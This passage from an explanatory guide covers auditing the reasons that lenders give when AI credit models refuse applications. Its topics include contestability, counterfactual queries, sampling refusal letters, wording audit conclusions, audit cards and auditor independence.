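Lenders may also delete records too early. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Ren and colleagues note that these logs must be kept for at least six months, although banks must keep them with the other documents that financial law requires. These duties don't yet apply to credit models. Six months would be too short for an applicant who believed the original letter, waited until her missed payment was more than a year old, and realised something was wrong only after a second refusal.

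A complete record can still be useless or false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that a decision record should answer, including who decided, under which rule, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and where to challenge it. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model graded it with only Brandes checking, but the fault is familiar. For example, a lender that writes "does not meet our criteria" has filled in the field without giving a reason.

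Brandes also points out that nobody can tell a true record from a false one of the same form by reading the record alone. He cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues changing the content or timing of records, or falsifying them. The auditor should therefore check important entries against something the lender doesn't control, such as the applicant's own bank statements.

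### Recourse and contestability

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get a better result. Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision, and it assumes that the original decision was right. Contestability is the possibility of showing that the decision was wrong and having it reversed. If a loan requires savings of 10,000 euros, "Save another 500 euros" is good recourse for an applicant who has 9,500. Giving the same advice to an applicant who already has 10,200 would mean asking her to make up for the lender's mistake.

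To say when a decision is wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues hold organisations to their own aims. They assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and they don't ask whether this aim is morally right. They then define three things:

- The **normatively correct** decision matches the fact the bank cares about. It approves people who will repay and refuses people who won't.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is the one that a person's true data warrant. It approves her if P(repays | x) > τ, where x stands for her true data and τ is the probability the bank requires.
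- The **actual** decision approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the bank's model and x̃ is the data it has on file.

Suppose a lender requires a probability of repayment above 90%. An applicant's correct data would justify an estimate of 93%, but the model gives her 86% because her savings figure is wrong, so the refusal is epistemically incorrect. If she then lost her job and would have defaulted, the refusal would be normatively correct, but only by luck.

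Their four levels of contestability run from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What a refused applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender is wrong about her, because she would repay | Facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data warrant a different decision | Wrong input values, or equally good models that disagree |
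| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | A counterfactual or an Anchors explanation that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar to her | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |

### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

People often find an explanation suspicious because it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more would help her. The model is probably wrong somewhere, but the mistake could be either refusing her 1,344 marks or approving her for 1,382.

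They make the point precisely with an invented model. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The faulty model doubles scores below 0.5, and for higher scores its estimate falls back from 1 towards 0. As a result, it approves people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75. All three explanation methods can expose the fault without showing that the decision in question is wrong:

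- **Counterfactuals.** The model refuses a person with a score of 0.20 but would approve her at 0.26. Such similar people should get the same decision, so one of the two decisions is wrong. It is the approval, since somebody with a 26% chance of repaying shouldn't get the loan. Her own refusal is correct.
- **LIME.** Around a score of 0.60, the model's estimate falls as the score rises, which makes no sense. The estimate is 80% when it should be 60%, but both figures are above the cut-off, so the approval is correct.
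- **Anchors.** The model approves a person with a score of 0.55, and the explanation is that it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. Anyone who knows that scores below 0.5 don't justify a loan can see that this is wrong, but the error affects people at 0.49 and not her.

All of this depends on the rule of thumb, which may be wrong. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

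This argument covers explanations that people combine with general rules of thumb. Someone who knows her own file can do more with an explanation. An applicant who is told "We require 10,000 euros and you have 9,500" can't prove an error from that alone, but she knows which bank statement to look for. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge.

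### Evidence that justifies a reversal

**Wrong input values** are the simplest evidence to use. The auditor reruns the applicant's file with each correction alone and then with both:

| Savings | Income | Missed payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 euros, as recorded | 28,000 euros | One, as recorded | Refuse |
| 9,500 euros, as recorded | 28,000 euros | None, corrected | Refuse |
| 10,200 euros, corrected | 28,000 euros | One, as recorded | Approve |
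| 10,200 euros, corrected | 28,000 euros | None, corrected | Approve |

Correcting the savings figure alone overturns the refusal, but correcting the missed payment alone doesn't, because her income is still too low. The lender should correct the missed payment anyway.

A letter that mentioned only her income and the missed payment would have given her no reason to check the savings figure. Both reasons match the file and contributed to the refusal, but after proving that she had made the payment, she would have been refused again.

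The lender could object that its rule might be wrong about her even if it used the right figures. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the lender would then be questioning the model it relies on for everyone else.

**Equally good models that disagree** are evidence that a decision depended on chance. Suppose the lender trains 100 neural networks on the same data by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and all of them perform well enough to use. If 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve her, then at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever decision her data warrant. In general, the probability that a model produced in this way is wrong about a person is at least

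min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement as evidence that can warrant a reversal. But this lower bound can never exceed 50%, so it can show that a refusal was close to a coin toss, but not that an approval would have been right. The disagreement is a strong reason for a person to reconsider the case. To reverse the decision on this ground alone, the lender would need a policy on close cases, such as giving the applicant the benefit of the doubt when more than a third of the models approve her. The models also have to be a random sample, since either side could otherwise look for ones that favor it.

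**Neglected overruling facts** are facts the model did not use. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The refused applicant might show that she has paid a monthly rent of twice the loan instalment, on time, for eight years. The model's output may have been right given its data, but a decision should take account of all the available evidence.

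Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works if the lender requires a 50% probability of repayment, but not for the stricter thresholds that lenders use. Suppose a lender requires a probability above 90%, and 94 out of 100 applicants would repay. It approves them all and is wrong about six. New information then lets it divide them into 50 people who would all repay and 50 of whom 44 would, or 88%. The lender now refuses the second group and is wrong about 44 people. But a 90% threshold implies that a default costs the lender nine times as much as a lost customer, so its losses still fall from 54 units to 44. More evidence helps the lender achieve its aims, but it doesn't always reduce wrongful refusals.

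Overruling facts are also the hardest evidence to use. The lender can't use a model to work out how much eight years of rent payments should count, so the applicant has to argue for them and someone with authority has to listen. An auditor can check whether the lender has someone in that role and how often new facts have changed a result.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, since it lets them express their point of view and contest an automated decision. The argument is persuasive for submitting new facts and seeing one's own data, but a right to know how many alternative models disagreed is much more speculative. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling did not even give CK a way to test the agency's explanation.

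### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They count a decision as contestable if the person affected can get enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't enough to overturn the decision. A single counterfactual may meet this standard. For example, if a model would have offered a job applicant an interview had he been white, he has grounds to demand a review.

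But he may never see that counterfactual. Many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and the organisation can choose a harmless one, such as that he would have got the interview with another year of experience. Sending him all the relevant ones is impractical because someone would have to test combinations of characteristics too. For example, a model might show no bias by race or sex alone but still favour white men. With five such characteristics there are 31 combinations, and with ten there are 1,023.

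Huang and Grote therefore propose that people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. The person knows her own circumstances best, and the case worker can tell her which of them might matter. The refused applicant could ask what would happen with a clean payment record, learn that the system would still refuse her, and then try savings of 10,200 euros.

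She would try the second question only if she suspected that the savings figure was wrong. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because an error in its records makes her debts look too high for her income. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that it is easier and more reliable for the bank to show people their data and ask them to confirm it. For data errors, at least, a lender should do this before it offers any queries.

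Querying also has drawbacks. The answers can leak personal information or help a competitor copy the model, so Huang and Grote limit the number of questions, although any question this rules out might have been the useful one. Some people will use what they learn to game the system, and those who are already well off are likely to be best at it. Companies will object that they are giving away trade secrets, and case workers need salaries. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is acceptable, and they haven't tried the scheme on anyone.

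How much a few questions reveal depends on the model. If the savings limit could be anywhere from 0 to 20,000 euros, a person who halves the range with each question can find it to within about 300 euros in six questions. This does no harm if the letter already states the limit. Six questions would reveal very little about a network with 30 inputs, but 5,000 refused applicants who each asked six could pool 30,000 answers. A lender that limits the number of questions per person should also consider such pooling.

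The answers have to come from the model version that made the disputed decision. The lender also shouldn't use the questions against the person who asked them. For example, it shouldn't assume that someone who asks what would happen if she lost her job expects to lose it.

### Justification and explanation

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) thinks that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give a refused borrower. Developers created methods such as SHAP to improve their own models, and in earlier studies lawyers who saw the output were unsure how to interpret it. Much like ISO, he distinguishes what affected a decision from what justifies it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not an account of which neurons fired while she was deciding. If she consulted an expert, she can't simply write that the expert decided.

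Górski expects the same of a bank that uses a credit score. The bank should set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument leading from them to the refusal. He interprets the new Consumer Credit Directive this way, partly because it lets borrowers give their own view, and they need arguments to respond to.

A true explanation isn't enough to justify a decision. "The model gave your postcode a share of 40%" may be accurate, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the lender is allowed to use her postcode or what rule the lender thinks it is following. A justification would commit the lender to a rule that she and a court could examine.

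But a sound justification may not be the reason the system decided as it did. Suppose a neural network has replaced the three-line rule, while the lender's written policy still contains the same conditions. The network refuses an applicant who has savings of 9,500 euros, an income of 28,000 euros and one missed payment. An employee writes to her that she doesn't meet the policy. The facts are correct, the policy is lawful and the conclusion follows. The auditor then reruns her file and finds that the network would also refuse her with savings of 15,000 euros, but would approve her if she lived in a different postcode. Saving another 500 euros would therefore not help her, and the letter would conceal what may be unlawful discrimination.

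The auditor should therefore rerun the file without the stated grounds even when the justification looks sound. This matters even more if lenders adopt Górski's suggestion that language models might write the justifications, because a convincing one would then take almost no effort to produce.

Judges, too, may decide by intuition and find the reasons afterwards, as Górski could reply, but an auditor can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. As Brandes recounts, the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that a government agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not provide new ones. The ruling doesn't bind a private lender, but an auditor can apply the same principle by recording when each reason first appeared.

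A lender can properly correct the problem by having an employee with the authority to approve the loan disregard the network's result and reassess the file under the written policy. If she refuses the loan for reasons in the policy, those are the real reasons for a new decision, which has its own date. The lender should tell the applicant that this is a new decision, and it must still explain the original one.

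## Reporting the findings and acting on them

By the end of the tests, the auditor has many reruns, records and results. The lender's managers need to know what is wrong, what to do about it and by when, and applicants need to know whether they can rely on their letters.

### What a finding contains

Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* lists five elements of a traditional finding: the criteria, the condition (what the auditor found), its effect, its cause and a recommendation. For an explainability audit, it helps to state the gap between the criteria and the condition separately, because the lender is most likely to dispute that part. A finding also needs a deadline and the name of someone responsible for meeting it.

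Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the 5,000 refusal letters that the invented lender sent last year, reruns the files, and finds that four letters blame a missed payment that made no difference. The finding could look like this:

| Element | Finding on the refusal letters |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Every letter gives the grounds that produced the refusal. The lender agreed to this before the tests began. |
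| Evidence | The auditor reran 60 randomly drawn files under the rule in force on the date of each letter. Four letters gave only a missed payment as the reason, but the rule still refused those applications without it. |
| Gap | The criterion allows no false letters, and 6.7% of the sample were false. The rate among all 5,000 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. |
| Cause | An employee picks one reason from a list, and nobody compares it with the rule. |
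| Consequence | Applicants may wait for the missed payment to lapse, apply again and receive another refusal. This could affect about 330 people a year, and plausibly as few as 90 or as many as 810. |
| Remedy | The lender takes the reasons from the rule's own results, and corrects last year's false letters. |
| Deadline | 30 days for new letters and 90 days for the corrections. The head of lending is responsible. |

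The cause is the easiest element to get wrong. If the auditor blames a careless employee when the form lets her choose only one reason, the lender might send her on a training course that would achieve nothing. An auditor who hasn't established the cause should say so. The remedy should state what the lender has to achieve and leave the design to the lender, since an auditor who designed the new letters would later have to judge their own work.

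The auditor then rates each criterion as met, not met or undetermined. "Undetermined" covers missing records and refused access, and the lender shouldn't be able to advertise it as a pass. The report lists unmet criteria in order of harm, so a false reason comes before a missing phone number. It should also state how sure the auditor is. *Frontier AI auditing* proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for safety and security audits of leading AI developers. In a loan audit, one sentence is enough, such as "We reran the files ourselves" or "The lender ran the tests and sent us the results".

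Deadlines matter because organisations can accept a critical report and then do little. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors' report of July 2020 was scathing, but Facebook promised only to adopt more of their proposals, and nothing obliged it to do so. Before closing the finding on the loan letters, the auditor should check a new sample of letters sent after the change rather than rely on the lender's word that it has fixed the problem.

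### How many letters to check

If the lender stores its reasons as codes, software can compare all 5,000 with the rule. The auditor needs a sample only when a person has to read the letters.

If the auditor reads 59 randomly drawn letters and finds no defects, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the letters are defective. If 5% were defective, the chance of drawing 59 good letters would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and it would be smaller at any higher defect rate. With 58 letters the chance would be 5.1%, just above the usual 5% limit. A clean sample of 59 is still compatible with almost 250 defective letters a year.

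The calculation works only if the auditor draws the letters from a complete list of refusals and decides beforehand what counts as a defect. If the lender can't find one of the letters, the auditor should count it as defective rather than replace it, because otherwise the lender could hide defective letters by claiming to have lost them.

A sample of 59 is also hard on good lenders. If only 1% of a lender's letters are defective, it still has a 45% chance of having at least one in the sample. A larger sample can allow for a few defects and provide the same assurance that fewer than 5% are defective:

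| Defective letters allowed | Letters to draw | Chance that a lender with 1% defective letters passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. Suppose they draw 59 letters and, if they find one defect, draw another 34 to try to pass the lender under the second row. A lender with 5% defective letters would then have a 7.5% chance of passing overall, instead of about 5%.

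Four defective letters in 60 is a rate of 6.7%. By the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 16.2%. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.4% to 13.0%, but it is unreliable with so few defects.

Whether this result should fail the system depends on the limit that everyone agreed on before the tests:

- **No false letters.** The system fails, and would have failed with one. This is the right limit for a three-line rule.
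- **1%.** It fails, because the whole interval is above the limit.
- **5%.** The sample doesn't settle whether the true rate is above or below the limit. The system should still fail if the lender has to show that its letters are good enough, which is reasonable when applicants bear the cost of the errors. The auditor should then write that the lender has not shown the rate to be below 5%, and not that the rate is above it.
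- **20%.** It passes, though it is hard to see how anyone could justify such a limit for false reasons.

The auditor should also check what the four false letters have in common. If only 12 people in the sample had missed a payment and all four false letters went to them, the rate of false letters in that group is one in three. The auditor should report this and sample more letters sent to that group.

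### Wording the conclusion

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Suppose the auditor had checked 59 letters and found nothing wrong. A bad conclusion would be:

> The lender's AI system is explainable and complies with the law.

The auditor checked some letters, but this sentence covers the whole system, every audience and every legal duty, with no end date. The lender could print it in an advertisement for years. A better conclusion is:

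> We checked 59 refusal letters, drawn at random from the 5,000 that the lender sent in the year to 30 September 2026. We reran each application under the loan rule in force at the time, and every rerun confirmed the reasons in the letter. We are 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of that year's letters give false reasons. We did not test whether applicants understand the letters, or whether the figures in their files were correct.

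A lender that quotes the audit will want to leave out the last sentence, so the contract should require it to quote the conclusion in full.

### Audit cards and versions of the report

A reader also needs to know who did the audit and on what terms. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of this context, either as a separate document or as part of the main report. It has six headings, and under each the auditor should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. For the loan audit, a short card might contain:

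| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | A statistician and a consumer-credit lawyer, neither of whom has worked for the lender |
| What they examined | Last year's refusal letters, but not the company that supplies the account data. The findings lapse if the rule or the letter changes. |
| How | Reruns of 60 files, and a comprehension test with 180 people |
| Access and resources | The full rule, exact input values and the lender's test system, for 15 working days |
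| Integrity | The lender chose the auditors from three bidders and paid a fixed fee. It could correct factual errors but not change findings. |
| Review and communication | An outside statistician checked the sampling. Readers can report errors to a published address. |

Auditors often leave the less comfortable information out of their reports. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 that evaluated leading AI models, giving each heading 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports gave any details of how the company selected the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired for comparison tests. None of the 20 reports stated when its results would become obsolete.

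These scores measure only disclosure, so an auditor who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would get full marks for review. A card can also contain false entries, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that checking them is difficult.

The ten experts they interviewed included some who said that policymakers have little time or technical background for such reports and read them at a high level. One report for everyone would therefore suit few people. wildandempty, in *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a blog post, suggests a short public summary with a confidential technical annex, which is a sensible division. For the loan audit:

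- The public gets the conclusion, the ratings and the card, in language that the auditor has tried out on a few applicants.
- The lender's board gets all the findings, with causes and deadlines.
- The regulator, and any later auditor, also gets the annex, with enough files, settings and results to repeat the tests.
- People who received a false letter get a corrected one. A public summary wouldn't tell them that their own letter was wrong.

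### When to audit again

Staufer and colleagues write that an evaluation could become obsolete after changes such as substantial further training of the model, new system components or a new context of use. When evaluating explanations, the auditor can be more specific about which tests to repeat.

If the lender raises its savings requirement to 12,000 euros but leaves 10,000 in the letter template, every letter that mentions the requirement is wrong from that day. The auditor should therefore repeat the fidelity tests when the model changes, but can keep the comprehension test results if the wording stays the same.

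The lender's data may change if it switches to another supplier of account data or starts lending to self-employed people with irregular incomes. The auditor should then check the new inputs against applicants' own documents and draw a sample of letters from the new group.

A translated letter needs a new comprehension test with its new readers, because it may be as accurate as the original but much harder to follow. It also needs a check for changes in meaning, such as "and" becoming "or".

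Suppose the lender normally gets about four complaints a month about the reasons in its letters. If complaints arrive independently, ten or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 120. A month with ten is therefore a good reason to look again, and so are three complaints that quote the same sentence.

The auditor should also set a date for the next audit, to be kept even if none of this happens, because many people never complain. The contract should require the lender to report changes, since an outside auditor would otherwise learn of them late or not at all.

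### Who should do the audit

Internal auditors know the organisation and can check letters every month. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, argues that outside assessors complement internal teams but can't replace them. But internal auditors may lack the technical skills, since programming is not their core skill, as Damen, Wiersma and colleagues note in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*. The paper suggests that they use explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME to check compliance, despite the methods' known weaknesses. An auditor who used the lender's own SHAP software to check its SHAP charts would find that the results matched exactly, but would learn nothing about the model. Internal auditors should report to the board and not to the head of lending, whose letters they are judging.

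An outside firm can be more independent, but the lender usually chooses and pays it. A lender that dislikes one firm's findings can hire another next year. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators of leading AI companies keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. These conditions would work equally well for a lender. They would rule out a firm that also sells the lender its explanation software, but a firm that met them would still have a reason to please the lender, because it would hope to be hired again. A multi-year contract that the lender can't cancel over an unwelcome finding would help.

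A regulator doesn't depend on the lender's fees and may have legal powers to demand records that a private auditor has to negotiate for. But it can examine only a few of the organisations it oversees and may lack specialists. A workable arrangement for a loan system is for the lender to run frequent internal checks and get an outside audit whenever the stakes are high, and for the regulator to repeat some of those audits to see whether it gets the same results.

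### Audits that lend unearned credibility

The German Marshall Fund warns of "audit-washing", in which a company gets credit for an audit too weak to find its faults. Such an audit can be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to stop asking questions. One of the fund's examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period. This is partly because such assessments measure a company against its own goals. The lender could pass one by setting itself the goal of sending every refused applicant a letter within five days.

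A legal requirement to audit AI systems isn't enough if it covers too little. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Publishing the criteria before the audit is probably the best protection, because outsiders can then object to lenient ones. Accreditation, in which an official body checks that auditors are competent and independent, would help a lender's customers recognise a serious audit firm. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run such a scheme for assessors of AI models. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that a credible market also protects careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. The argument is sound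 even though established firms benefit from rules that keep competitors out, because a lender that only wants a certificate will buy the cheapest. But accreditation can't show that a particular audit was good, so readers would still need the card and the list of what the auditor didn't test.

Legal liability for false assurance would give auditors a stronger reason to be careful, but it could also make them timid. NTIA's *independent evaluations*, part of a US government report, cites a commenter who thought that auditors facing liability should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Auditors who feared being sued might test whether a rerun confirms the stated reason, but avoid judging whether an explanation is a fair account of how a neural network reached its decision. They should therefore be liable for claiming to have done tests they didn't do, or for hiding what they found,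 but not for an honest judgement that turns out to be wrong.
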